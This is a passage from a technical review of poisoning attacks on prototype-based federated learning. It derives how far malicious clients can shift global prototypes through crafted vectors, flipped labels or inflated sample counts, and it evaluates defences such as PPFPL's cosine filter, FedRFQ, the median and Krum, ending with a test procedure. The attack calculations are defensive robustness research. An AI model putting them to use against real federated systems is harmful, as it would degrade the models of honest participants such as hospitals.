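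FedSAF penalises only differences in arrangement. In one version, the client subtracts the mean from its vectors and takes the dot product of every pair. It does the same for the global prototypes, then compares the two tables of products by cosine similarity. In the example, this loss is zero.

The method needs clients with several classes. If a client has only two, subtracting the average of the two class means always leaves two opposite vectors, so after scaling the tables are identical whatever the client has learned. The class-level loss is then always zero, and only the sample-level loss has any effect. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, in which FedSAF beat the best direct matching method by 3.3 points at α = 0.5 but by 1.7 at α = 0.1, where clients have fewer classes.

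### Separating shared knowledge from regularisation

Even a gain over λ = 0 doesn't prove that clients learned from one another, because the per-sample consistency loss also tightens each class into a cluster. Wen and colleagues found that this tightening raised accuracy on a single computer, so a client might benefit just as much from a target that contains nothing from other clients.

To test this, a developer can add a second baseline in which each client trains toward its own prototypes from the previous round, and tune λ separately for that baseline. Any further gain from the global prototypes must come from other clients. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report such a test.

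The closest evidence comes from AlignFed, an older method that Wu and colleagues included. Its global prototypes are fixed points spread evenly over a sphere, chosen without using any client data. With nine architectures and α = 0.1, AlignFed reached 85.80% on CIFAR-10 and 41.88% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.81% and 41.07% for FedProto. On Tiny ImageNet, FedProto was ahead by 0.8 points at α = 0.1 and by 2.4 at α = 0.5. The averaged prototypes seem to have carried useful information on Tiny ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 results show no sign of this.

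AlignFed isn't a perfect control, because its clients upload as much data as LG-FedAvg's clients, which share their decision heads. But LG-FedAvg did slightly worse than training alone on CIFAR-10, so sharing heads is unlikely to explain AlignFed's result there.

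## Calculating how far a malicious client can move a prototype

Clients that share prototypes train toward vectors that other participants partly control. The averaging formula determines how much control each participant has, so a developer can calculate how far a participant can move a prototype without having to run an attack. Measuring how much accuracy the clients then lose requires an experiment.

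### What an attacker can see and falsify

A threat model sets out who may be malicious, what they can see and what they can change. Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls some clients, including their data and training, and sees the global prototypes those clients receive. The attacker can't change the server or the honest clients, but may know which classes the honest clients hold. For PPFPL, Zhang and colleagues assume malicious clients can work together but make up fewer than half of all clients.

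A malicious server would be more dangerous than any client because it could skip the averaging and send each client any vector. Clients couldn't check the average because they normally don't see one another's submissions. Limits on malicious clients are therefore useful only if the server averages honestly. PPFPL uses two servers and assumes that both follow the protocol, although they may try to infer private data from the prototypes.

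How many clients an attacker can control depends on how easy it is to join. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) divides earlier work on poisoning into two groups. One assumes that the attacker has taken over less than 1% of the real devices, which is expensive. The other assumes that more than 10% of clients are fakes, which an attacker can run cheaply on one machine with free phone emulators. Services such as Gboard have protections against fake clients, but systems built on third-party software may not. A network of 20 hospitals fits neither group, because fake hospitals are hard to register but one compromised real hospital is 5% of the clients.

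A malicious client can falsify four things:

- **Its images.** The client alters them, trains normally and sends the resulting averages.
- **Its labels.** If a client has 60 real 4s and relabels 40 5s as 4s, its prototype for 4 lies 40% of the way from its average 4 to its average 5. Relabelling also lets it submit a prototype for a class it doesn't have.
- **The vector.** The client skips the calculation and sends any numbers it chooses.
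- **The sample count.** In a weighted average, a higher count gives its vector more influence.

Zhang and colleagues argue that prototypes remove the effect of a tampered label distribution. This is true of changes to the number of images per class if the average is unweighted, but relabelled images still change the average.

An attacker who falsifies only data can send only averages of vectors that its extractor produces. If the extractor's last step replaces negative numbers with zero, for example, its prototypes can't contain negative values. This protection is weak because a client that runs its own code can send anything. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) also proved, in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, that for certain personalised systems with convex losses, data poisoning can achieve the same result as any converging attack with falsified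 gradients. In their MNIST test, 2,000 crafted images were effective against 60,000 honest ones. The proof covers linear models and, at most, the last layer of a deep network, so it doesn't establish what data poisoning can do to prototypes.

### The displacement formula

For one class, let $s$ be the attacker share, the total weight of the malicious clients in the average. Let $H$ be the weighted mean of the honest clients' prototypes and $Q$ the weighted mean of the vectors that the malicious clients send. The server computes

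$$\bar P = (1-s)\,H + s\,Q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar P - H = s\,(Q-H)$$

The global prototype moves away from the honest mean by the attacker share times the distance between the attackers' mean and the honest mean. To move it to a target $T$, the attackers need

$$Q = H + \frac{T-H}{s}$$

Suppose the attacker share is 0.1, the honest mean is (4, 0) and the attacker wants the global prototype to be (0, 4). The attacker has to send (4, 0) + 10 × (−4, 4) = (−36, 40). The server's average is then (0, 4).

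Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious participant can make a weighted sum of gradients equal any vector, as long as the weights are fixed and its own isn't zero. The proof is plain algebra, so it also holds for prototypes.

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what everyone else sends. A FedProto client doesn't, but it can calculate the previous round's honest mean from the global prototype, its own submission and its share:

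$$H = \frac{\bar P - s\,Q}{1-s}$$

If the attacker doesn't know its share $s$, it can estimate it by changing its submission and measuring how far the global prototype moves. If it uses the honest mean $H$ from the last round, it misses its target by $1-s$ times the distance the honest mean has moved since. Farhadkhani and colleagues built a gradient attack on the same idea. On MNIST, one attacker used it to take over a global model shared with ten honest clients, each with 6,000 images.

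A server can catch (−36, 40) by its length, which is about 54, while the honest mean $H$ has length 4. If the server rejects every vector longer than $R$, the shift is at most $s(R+\|H\|)$. With $R = 4$, the attacker can move the prototype by at most 0.8, but needs to move it by 5.7.

PPFPL requires each vector a client submits to have length 1. Its servers check this by computing the vector's dot product with itself under encryption, and they remove any client whose result isn't 1. Two vectors of length at most 1 are at most 2 apart, so attackers can shift the prototype by at most twice their share, or 0.2 for a share of 0.1.

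PPFPL's consistency loss compares only directions, so the angle matters more than the distance. The largest shift comes from sending the exact opposite of the honest mean, but this only shortens the average, from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0), and its direction stays the same. The most that an attacker can turn the global prototype is

$$\theta_{\max} = \arcsin\frac{s}{(1-s)\,\|H\|}$$

If the fraction exceeds one, the attacker can point the prototype in any direction. The honest clients' mean has length $\|H\| = 1$ when they agree perfectly and gets shorter as they disagree, which makes the prototype easier to turn. An attacker with a share of 0.1 can turn it by 6° when $\|H\| = 1$ and by 13° when $\|H\| = 0.5$.

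The table gives the calculated limits for several attacker shares. The second and third columns use the honest mean (4, 0). The last two columns assume unit-length vectors, and the last also assumes that honest clients agree perfectly.

| Attacker share | Vector needed to reach (0, 4) | Its length | Largest shift | Largest turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | (−76, 80) | 110 | 0.10 | 3° |
| 0.1 | (−36, 40) | 54 | 0.20 | 6° |
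| 1/3 | (−8, 12) | 14 | 0.67 | 30° |
| 0.5 | (−4, 8) | 9 | 1.00 | 90° |

The effect of a shift depends on how far apart the classes are. Two unit-length prototypes at right angles are 1.41 apart, so moving one of them by 0.2 won't change which prototype is nearest to an image at the centre of its class, but it could for images near the boundary.

### Attacks over many rounds

These limits apply to a single round. Honest clients then train toward the poisoned prototype, so their next local prototypes move closer to it, and so does the honest mean. Zeng and colleagues compared rounds 80 and 160 of an attack on FedProto and saw honest prototypes gradually converging on the manipulated global prototype.

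A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let $H_0$ be the honest mean that the clients' own data would produce without any consistency loss. Suppose that after each round the honest mean lies a fraction $w$ of the way from $H_0$ to the latest global prototype. A larger λ gives a larger $w$. If the attackers keep sending the same $Q$, the global prototype settles at

$$\bar P - H_0 = \frac{s}{1-w(1-s)}\,(Q-H_0)$$

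With an attacker share of 0.1, the fraction is 0.1 at $w=0$, 0.18 at $w=0.5$ and 0.53 at $w=0.9$. An attacker with a tenth of the weight can pull the prototype more than halfway to its own vector if honest clients follow the global prototypes closely enough. Real training is less regular than this, so these numbers are a reason for developers to test long attacks rather than a forecast.

### Classes with few holders

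One attacker among 20 clients with equal amounts of data has 5% of the weight in FedAvg. With prototypes, its share depends on how many clients have examples of the class. If only two honest clients do, the attacker has a third of the weight in an unweighted average.

Classes with few honest holders can easily arise by chance. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with three of ten classes per client, each class has six holders on average. If each of 19 honest clients holds each digit with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that a particular digit has at most two honest holders is about 5%, and the chance that at least one of the ten digits does is 38%. A malicious client can target such a digit because it can claim to hold any class.

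Selecting a random subset of clients each round makes this worse. Suppose the server picks five of the 20 clients, and five honest clients hold the class. In 26% of the rounds in which the attacker takes part, it will be the only selected client that holds the class. Its share is then 1, so it can send its target as its prototype.

A small proportion of malicious clients can be a majority for one class. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious and only three honest clients hold a rare class. If all four attackers submit a prototype for that class, they control 57% of an equally weighted average. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) explains that most robust aggregation rules, which replace the average with something harder to manipulate, assume that attackers are fewer than half of the clients in a round. For prototypes, this must hold for each class separately. Many of these rules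 also need an estimate of the number of attackers, which is usually unknown, according to *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025). A server that aggregates prototypes would need an estimate for every class.

If two clients hold a class and one is malicious, no rule can identify the honest one from the vectors alone. Suppose the server receives (4, 0) and (0, 4). It would receive the same pair whichever client was lying, so any rule must produce the same output in both cases. The two vectors are 5.66 apart, so that output is at least 2.83 from the honest prototype in one of the cases. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a similar result for personalised models, where no algorithm can give their guarantee if at least half the participants are malicious.

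An honest majority doesn't remove the problem when honest clients differ. Suppose two clients send (4, 0) and a third sends (0, 4). If the third is malicious, the honest mean is (4, 0). If instead one of the first two is malicious and copied the other, which Zhang and colleagues list in *SoK* as the mimic attack, the honest mean is (2, 2). The server receives the same prototypes in both cases, so a rule that gets the first right is off by 2.83 in the second, half the distance between the honest prototypes. Farhadkhani and colleagues' general lower bound on the error is $F/(N-F)$ times the largest difference between honest participants, for $F$ attackers among $N$ participants. With one attacker, the fraction is 1/2 for three participants but only 1/19 for 20.

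*LiD-FL* (2024) discusses two options for systems that share weights and have a malicious majority, but neither transfers easily to FedProto. In the first, the server uses a trusted public dataset. FedProto's server has no feature extractor, so it can't turn trusted images into a prototype unless it also trains a model whose feature space matches the clients'. In the second, the server returns a list of models, at least one of which is acceptable. If FedProto's server returned both candidate prototypes for a class held by two clients, the honest client could recognise only its own and would learn nothing from sharing.

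### False sample counts

Suppose ten clients have 100 samples of a class each, but one claims to have 1,000. Its share of the average rises from 10% to 1,000/1,900, or 53%. To move the global prototype from (4, 0) to (0, 4), it needs to send (−3.6, 7.6), which has length 8.4, compared with 54 at a 10% share. If it claims 89,100 samples, its share is 99% and the vector is about (−0.04, 4.04). This is almost the same length as an honest one, so a length check gives little protection if the server accepts any count.

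*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight attack and describes two forms. An attacker with a normal amount of data can claim to have far more, or one with very little data can claim to have a normal amount. The second form is harder to notice because the claimed count looks ordinary.

Experiments with weight sharing confirm that false counts lower accuracy. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had one client triple its reported count in rounds of ten clients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points across four methods. Their remedy, FedDua, estimates the amount of data from the client's gradients and weight changes, which a server that receives only prototypes does not have.

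Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested more extreme claimed sample counts. A single client that reported ten million samples degraded the model even when the server replaced the average with a weighted median or a trimmed mean, two common robust rules. They recommend capping the counts. The server assumes that some proportion of clients, such as 10%, is malicious, and chooses the highest cap at which the 10% of clients with the largest counts have no more than half the total weight. The cap gave accuracy comparable to the full counts when there were no attackers, and combining it with a robust rule kept the model accurate under attack.

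A prototype server would have to apply the cap to each class. In the ten-client example, a cap of 300 reduces the attacker's share from 53% to 25%, and a cap of 100 reduces it to 10%. But no cap can reduce it below an equal share, which is a third when three clients hold the class. Ignoring the counts has the same limit, and it also gives a fake client with one image as much influence as a hospital with thousands. If an attacker can add fake clients freely, eight of them would outweigh two honest holders by four to one.

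### Which clients a poisoned prototype reaches

Under FedProto's loss, a poisoned prototype for 5 directly affects only clients that hold 5s, such as client B in the earlier example (4s and 5s) but not client A (2s, 3s and 4s). It can still affect A indirectly, because B uses one extractor for all its classes. Training toward a false 5 can therefore move B's 4s, and B's next prototype for 4 enters the average that A receives. If B has half the weight for 4 and its prototype for 4 moves by 0.2, the global prototype moves by 0.1. An attacker can affect A directly by submitting false prototypes for all ten digits.

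A contrastive loss also pushes A's features away from the prototype for 5, so moving that prototype affects A directly. If the attacker moves it exactly onto the prototype for 4, the pull toward 4 and the push away from 5 cancel. With only those two classes, the loss is then always log 2 and has no effect on A's 4s. Moving the false prototype for 5 slightly to one side of the 4s would push A's features toward the other side. An auditor should check the loss in the code. Zhang and colleagues, for example, say that prototype learning generally pushes samples away from other classes, but the loss they give for PPFPL only pulls samples toward their own class.

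An attacker can also change a client's predictions without affecting its training. If the client labels each input by the nearest of all the global prototypes, an attacker who moves the global prototype for 5 into the middle of the 4s can make the client label 4s as 5s as soon as it downloads the new prototypes. This works even if the client has no 5s, and lowering λ doesn't prevent it.

| How honest clients use global prototypes | Clients that a false 5 reaches directly | What it changes |
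|---|---|---|
| FedProto's loss, prediction with the head | Those with 5s | Feature extractor |
| Contrastive loss over all classes, prediction with the head | All | Feature extractor |
| FedProto's loss, nearest prototype among the client's own classes | Those with 5s | Feature extractor and predictions |
| FedProto's loss, nearest prototype among all classes | All | Predictions everywhere, and extractors of clients with 5s |

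Sharing weights gives an attacker more influence over honest clients and more information about their models. The displacement formula also applies to weights, with $H$ and $Q$ as whole models, so a malicious client can change every layer, including the rows of the decision head for classes it has never seen. Honest clients then start training from the altered model. When clients share prototypes instead, honest clients keep their own weights, and the attacker can influence their training only through the consistency loss, whose gradient doesn't reach the head. The attacker also doesn't receive a copy of the honest clients' models, so it is harder to predict how those models will respond.

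Prototypes are still at a disadvantage because fewer clients contribute to each average. With 20 equal clients, a FedAvg attacker has to magnify its change to the model 20 times to replace the global model, but an attacker with a third of the weight for a rare class has to magnify its change only three times to replace that class's prototype. Systems that send both prototypes and model weights, such as FedProc and FPL, are open to both attacks.

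## Testing and filtering attacks that lower accuracy

A malicious client can lower other clients' accuracy by tampering with its own data. It can change the inputs (feature tampering), for example by replacing an image's pixels with noise, or change the labels (label flipping). The *SoK* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues lists three ways to flip labels: picking wrong labels at random, reversing the order of the classes (so that a 2 becomes a 7), or giving every sample the same chosen label.

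### How tampered data moves a prototype

Flipped labels pull a prototype toward the wrong class. Suppose the true class means are (4, 0) for the digit 4 and (0, 4) for 5. If 30% of the samples a client labels as 4 are really 5s, its prototype for 4 is (2.8, 1.2), which is 30% of the way to the true mean for 5. With an attacker share of 0.2, the global prototype then moves 6% of the way, to (3.76, 0.24), by the displacement formula from the previous section.

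Swapping the labels of two classes does more damage because it moves both prototypes. If malicious clients together hold a share $s$ of each class and send their 5s as 4s and their 4s as 5s, the distance between the two global prototypes shrinks by a factor of $1-2s$. The distance is 60% of its original value at a share of 0.2, 20% at 0.4, and zero at 0.5. Above 0.5, each prototype is closer to the other class's true average than to its own.

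These figures assume that the malicious client computes its prototypes with an extractor trained on true labels. A client that also trains on the flipped labels may undo part of its own attack, because its consistency loss pulls the mislabelled 5s toward the global prototype for 4. If that training succeeds, the client's prototype for 4 will be close to an honest client's. Tests of label flipping should include extractors trained on true labels and extractors trained on flipped ones.

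The results for PPFPL are evidence against Zhang and colleagues' claim that a tampered label distribution doesn't affect prototypes. In their plot of prototypes from a CIFAR-10 test with 20% malicious clients, the prototypes from clients with flipped labels were far from those of honest clients, as were the prototypes from clients with tampered features. The two attacks also had similar effects on accuracy.

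### PPFPL's length check and cosine filter

PPFPL is meant for a small number of large organisations, such as hospitals. Of its two servers, the Aggregator receives encrypted prototypes and the Verifier holds the key to decrypt them. The encryption scheme, CKKS, allows the Aggregator to add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. In each round:

1. Each client scales its local prototypes to length 1, encrypts them and sends them to the Aggregator.
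2. The servers check the lengths and remove any client that fails. A client must therefore send nothing for a class it doesn't hold, because a vector of zeros would get it removed.
3. For each class, the Aggregator averages all the submissions. Zhang and colleagues call the result the trusted prototype, although it includes the malicious submissions.
4. The servers calculate the cosine similarity $q_k$ between each submission and this average. A submission below a threshold χ gets weight 0, and any other gets weight $q_k$.
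5. The global prototype is the weighted average of the submissions. The servers return it encrypted, and the clients decrypt it.

Suppose five clients hold a class. Three honest ones send (1, 0) and two malicious ones send the opposite, (−1, 0). The average is (0.2, 0). The honest submissions have similarity 1 to this average and the malicious ones have −1, so the filter removes the attack completely. With three malicious clients and two honest ones, the average is (−0.2, 0), and the filter removes the honest submissions instead. The result is (−1, 0), which is worse than the unfiltered average.

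Less extreme vectors pass the filter. If the two malicious clients send (0, 1), the average is (0.6, 0.4). The honest vectors have a similarity of 0.83 to this average and the malicious ones 0.55, so all five submissions pass even at a threshold of 0.5. The weights reduce the attackers' influence only from 40% to 31%.

A threshold of 0 may reject nothing when attackers only tamper with data. In a standard ResNet18, the penultimate-layer features are never negative, so no two prototypes can be more than 90° apart. Every submission from such an extractor therefore has a positive similarity to the average, and only the weights can reduce its influence.

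The encrypted procedure also differs from the rule in step 4. The servers cannot compare an encrypted similarity with χ directly, so the Aggregator rescales both to the range 0 to 1 and computes the larger of the two. Every submission below the threshold then has the same value, the rescaled χ. The Verifier gives weight 0 to every submission with the smallest value in the class. If all the submissions are above the threshold, however, the Verifier still drops the lowest one, even though it is acceptable. If only two clients hold the class, their similarities to their average are equal, so the Verifier drops both, leaving nothing to average.

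The remaining weights are also closer to equal, because the procedure uses the rescaled similarities. For example, similarities of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.6 and 0.9. An auditor can test an implementation on a class held by two honest clients, where it should return the average of their prototypes.

Encrypting prototypes is faster than encrypting whole models. Each client took 0.62 seconds to encrypt and 0.40 seconds to decrypt, compared with at least 1.42 and 1.19 seconds in two systems that encrypt model updates.

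### PPFPL's accuracy under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested PPFPL with λ = 1 and 20 clients, which held three classes each on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Malicious clients randomly scrambled the features of all their training data throughout the run. The table gives the average accuracy of the honest clients. FMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset, malicious clients | Plain average | Average of unit-length vectors | Filter, χ = 0 | Filter, χ = 0.2 | Filter, χ = 0.5 |
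|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 80.97% | 81.66% | 83.59% | 83.10% | 83.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 79.53% | 81.61% | 83.57% | 83.67% | 83.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 78.08% | 81.38% | 83.45% | 83.35% | 83.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 78.00% | 80.74% | 83.05% | 83.27% | 82.94% |
| FMNIST, 40% | 85.29% | 87.62% | 90.23% | 90.41% | 90.04% |
| MNIST, 40% | 93.14% | 94.54% | 96.75% | 96.51% | 96.48% |

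With 40% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, scaling the vectors to length 1 recovered 2.7 points and the filter another 2.3, so more than half of the improvement came from scaling, the simpler measure.

The filter may do more than remove attackers, perhaps because weighting by similarity also helps when every client is honest. It added 1.9 points with 10% malicious clients and 2.3 with 40%. If it worked only by blocking attackers, its benefit should have grown more with four times as many of them. Comparing runs with and without the filter when there are no attackers would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

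The choice of threshold made little difference, at most 0.7 points in any row of the table. In a separate comparison on MNIST with the same settings, PPFPL with 20% malicious clients reached 97.74%, while Zhang and colleagues give 97.20% for χ = 0, so half-point differences between thresholds may be chance.

PPFPL's advantage looks much larger in the comparison with other defences. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients and the same mix of classes, PPFPL reached 83.44% accuracy. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 57.90%. ShieldFL and PBFL, which filter encrypted model updates, reached 57.84% and 39.46%. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, reached 56.90%.

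But all four rival methods produce one global model that has to distinguish ten classes, whereas each PPFPL client has a personal model for about three. This difference probably explains much of the gap. When clients held six classes on average, PPFPL's accuracy fell to 74.64% and Krum's rose to 68.65%, so PPFPL's lead shrank from 25.5 points to 6. The difference in models is also why PPFPL under attack could beat FedAvg without an attack, as Zhang and colleagues report. A fairer test would apply Krum and the other rules to prototypes, so that the clients' models stay the same and only the server's rule changes.

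### Does local training limit the damage?

Even with no protection, honest clients in the CIFAR-10 test had 78% accuracy when 40% of clients were malicious. PPFPL also remained accurate with 60% and 80% malicious clients, although its design assumes a limit of one half. Zhang and colleagues explain that honest clients learn mainly from their own data and that a poisoned prototype affects only part of their training. It doesn't reach the decision head, and Zeng and colleagues identified this as the obstacle to backdoors.

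This explanation is plausible, but the same result would occur if sharing prototypes contributed little, because clients that barely use the global prototypes lose little when someone falsifies them. To distinguish the two explanations, a developer needs to know how accurate the honest clients would be if they trained alone, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. If they reached 75% alone, the plain average would leave them 3 points better off even under attack. If they reached 82%, the plain average would be harmful, and sharing with the filter would improve their accuracy by about 1 point.

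The closest substitute is their test of λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, since clients train almost alone at λ = 0.01. As λ increased, accuracy rose slightly with 20% or 40% malicious clients and tended to fall with 60% or 80%. Sharing therefore seems to have helped a little when most clients were honest and hurt when most were malicious. The slight gains suggest that most of the accuracy came from the clients' own data.

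The attack was also weak. Clients that scramble their features independently tend to send vectors that point in different directions and partly cancel in the average, which may explain why PPFPL's filter still worked with a malicious majority. Random vectors also don't push two classes together as swapped labels do, which works directly against the classification loss. If 60% of clients had agreed on one false vector, the average would have pointed toward it and the filter would have favoured those clients. High accuracy under scrambled features therefore doesn't show that the filter can stop clients that cooperate.

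Zhang and colleagues also prove that poisoning can raise an honest client's loss by only a limited amount per round, whatever the proportion of malicious clients. PPFPL's consistency loss uses cosine similarity, so it always lies between 0 and 2. When the server replaces the global prototypes, the loss can rise by at most 2, and multiplying by λ gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{after}} \le \mathcal L_{\text{before}} - \text{progress} + \text{noise} + 2\lambda$$

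with the same progress and noise terms as in FedProto's proof. The bound is valid for any number of attackers because it already allows for the worst possible prototype. But it is too loose to offer much reassurance. At λ = 1 the loss may rise by 2 in a round, whereas a model that guesses among three classes has a classification loss of only 1.1.

In FedProto's proof, the jump shrinks with the learning rate, because honest prototypes move only as fast as the clients' weights. A malicious client's vector can change completely from one round to the next, so the 2λ stays the same at any learning rate. The loss is certain to fall only if the progress exceeds 2λ. With the learning rate of 0.01 and the five local steps that Zhang and colleagues used, this requires an average squared gradient of more than 40 at λ = 1, even without any noise. Like FedProto's guarantee, this one will normally stop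 holding as gradients shrink.

The bound supports using a smaller λ when attacks are likely, but it depends on the cosine. FedProto's squared distance has no upper limit unless the server limits the lengths of the prototypes and the clients limit the lengths of their features.

### FedRFQ's group of servers

Unlike PPFPL, Yan and colleagues' FedRFQ spreads the work over several servers and is designed to work even if some are faulty or malicious. Clients send their local prototypes to the servers, which take turns as leader. The leader shares the prototypes with the other servers, filters them, calculates the global prototypes and proposes the result. The other servers each repeat the calculation and vote on the proposal. If $f$ servers may be malicious, a proposal needs $2f+1$ votes in each of two rounds. If the leader fails, another server takes over.

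This works only if no more than $(N-1)/3$, rounded down, of the $N$ servers are malicious. With more, the malicious servers could send different messages to different honest servers and prevent agreement. Four servers can tolerate one malicious server, and seven can tolerate two. Yan and colleagues calculate how likely a system is to stay within the limit when each server has the same independent chance of being malicious. At a 10% chance, the probability is 94.8% with four servers, 97.4% with seven and 99.8% with 20. Going from four servers to five lowers the probability to 91.9%, because five servers still tolerate only one malicious server. The chances are not independent if all the servers run the same software, because one security hole could compromise them all.

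Agreement among servers does not protect against falsified prototypes from clients, since honest servers will all calculate the same poisoned average. FedRFQ uses a separate filter for this. The leader averages the prototypes for each class and measures how far each client's prototypes are from these averages. It then discards all prototypes from the ψ clients with the largest distances and averages the rest.

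The filter always removes ψ clients, even when all are honest. Yan and colleagues don't explain how to combine a client's distances for several classes. If the leader adds them up, a client with five classes will look more suspicious than one with two, and an attacker who falsifies only one class may escape notice.

The filter does worse in an implementation that copies the mistaken averaging formula from the FedProto paper. Suppose five honest clients send (6, 0) and a malicious one sends (0, 0), with equal sample counts. The correct average is (5, 0), but the formula divides it by six again and gives (0.83, 0). The honest prototypes are 5.17 from this result and the malicious one is only 0.83 from it, so the filter discards an honest client.

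Yan and colleagues tested the filter on MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with two malicious clients out of 20. The attackers tampered with labels while avoiding large changes to their prototypes. Accuracy was higher with ψ = 1 or 2 than with ψ = 0 on all three datasets. It was about the same at ψ = 1 and ψ = 2, although ψ = 1 leaves at least one attacker in the average, so either one remaining attacker did little harm or the filter helps for some other reason. Yan and colleagues show these results only as bar charts, without exact figures, and don't specify how many labels the attackers changed.

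Their tables without an attack do include clients that train alone. On CIFAR-10 with three classes per client and a standard deviation of 2, those clients reached 68.15% and FedRFQ reached 83.82%. Poisoned prototypes can't affect a client that trains alone, so 68.15% would also be the right baseline under attack, provided it covers the same honest clients. But the figures for training alone exactly match those of Tan and colleagues, so they probably come from that earlier paper rather than from a new run on the same split.

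Yan and colleagues also extend FedProto's convergence proof to cover attacks. Their bound on the loss has an extra term, 2ε, where ε is the most the filter can change the average. They justify a small ε by assuming that attackers keep their vectors within the normal range to avoid detection. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who sends extreme vectors.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

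Both filters compare clients with an average that the attackers help to determine. Three common rules avoid this, and a server can apply any of them to the prototypes of each class:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each position of the vector.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values in each position and averages the rest.
- Krum returns one of the submitted vectors. If there are $n$ submissions, of which $f$ may be malicious, it adds up each vector's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the vector with the smallest total.

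Suppose four honest clients send the prototypes (4, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1) and (5, 1), and a malicious one sends (−36, 40). The mean of the honest prototypes is (4.5, 0.5).

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | (−3.6, 8.4) |
| Median | (4, 1) |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | (4.33, 0.67) |
| Krum, allowing for one attacker | One of the four honest vectors |

All three rules work well here because the honest clients nearly agree. Krum also needs more than $2f+2$ submissions to tolerate $f$ attackers, so it can tolerate one attacker only if at least five clients hold the class. Many of the experiments above average six clients per class, which is enough to tolerate one attacker but not two.

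Label skew makes honest clients' prototypes differ, so a rule that looks for outliers can mistake honest clients for attackers. Comparing prototypes class by class only partly solves this problem, because clients that hold the same class may have different feature extractors. A client with 4s and 9s has to learn features that separate the two digits, while a client with 4s and 1s can use much cruder features. Their prototypes for 4 may therefore differ even if their 4s look the same.

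Suppose four honest clients send the unit-length vector (1, 0) and a fifth, also honest, sends (0, 1). The median and the trimmed mean are both (1, 0), so the fifth client has no influence, and Krum selects one of the other four vectors. PPFPL's filter reduces the fifth client's influence from 20% to 6% at a threshold of 0 or 0.2, and to zero at 0.5. No rule can determine from these five vectors alone whether the odd one is an attack or comes from an honest client with unusual data. Such false alarms mainly affect clients whose data differs from the rest, and these clients may have the most to contribute.

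Measurements from systems that share weights show how much this can cost. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues averaged the accuracy of each rule over seven data-poisoning attacks, most of them backdoors. They created label skew with α = 0.5. These are the results on MNIST:

| Training and data | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One local step per round, IID | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.4% | 94.5% |
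| One local step per round, label skew | 94.7% | 93.2% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Several local steps per round, IID | 85.0% | 84.9% | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| Several local steps per round, label skew | 83.6% | 83.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |

With one local step per round, label skew lowered the accuracy of the median and Krum by about 20 points each and barely affected the plain mean. With several steps, the median and Krum still lost accuracy to label skew but were still more accurate than the mean. A developer therefore can't assume that a robust rule is safer than an average, or the reverse.

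There is also a theoretical reason to keep the average in some cases. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if attackers only falsify labels and clients' data differs enough, the plain mean's error is order-optimal, meaning no other rule can beat it by more than a constant factor. The proof covers systems that share gradients, but similar reasoning applies to prototypes, because relabelled images still produce ordinary feature vectors. A cap on vector length is a sensible first defence against invented vectors, since a generous cap is unlikely to exclude an honest client.

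Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-PFedproto*, add personalised layers before each client's decision layer so that its model fits its own data better, and combine this with a three-stage defence against data poisoning. They report strong robustness on four image datasets. One of the paper's keywords is kernel density estimation, a method that estimates how crowded each region of a space is. A filter built on it could accept two separate groups of honest prototypes, such as plain and crossed 7s, where a filter based on distance from the mean might reject one. It would still need several clients in each group, and it could also accept a group of cooperating attackers, because their prototypes would be just as crowded.

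### A test procedure

A test should measure how much accuracy an attack removes, how much the filter restores, and whether honest clients still do better than they would alone. This takes five runs, all with the same honest clients, data and starting weights. The accuracies are invented to show how to read the results.

| Run | Malicious clients | Filter | Honest clients' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|
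| Alone (λ = 0) | No effect | None | 80% |
| Clean | Left out | Off | 84% |
| Clean with filter | Left out | On | 83% |
| Attacked | Take part | Off | 77% |
| Attacked with filter | Take part | On | 82% |

In this example, sharing raises accuracy by 4 points when there is no attack, and the filter's false alarms lower it by 1 point. The attack lowers accuracy by 7 points, which leaves honest clients worse off than if they had trained alone. The filter recovers 5 of those points, so under attack, sharing is still 2 points more accurate than training alone.

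The clean runs leave out the malicious clients instead of having them behave honestly. If 40% of clients turn malicious, their good data is lost too, and even a perfect filter can't recover it. A comparison with 20 honest clients would wrongly attribute this loss to the filter. Having each client train alone is a realistic baseline to include. *RobustPFL*, a personalised system that shares no prototypes, uses it as a comparison method.

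The developer can then proceed as follows:

1. **Check the rule by hand.** Give the server's code a few small cases, including five identical prototypes, two honest holders, one holder, and a vector of zeros. Identical prototypes should come back unchanged.
2. **Start with data attacks.** Scramble the features, flip labels at random, and swap the labels of two similar classes. For the label attacks, compute the malicious prototypes once with an extractor trained on the false labels and once with one trained on the true labels.
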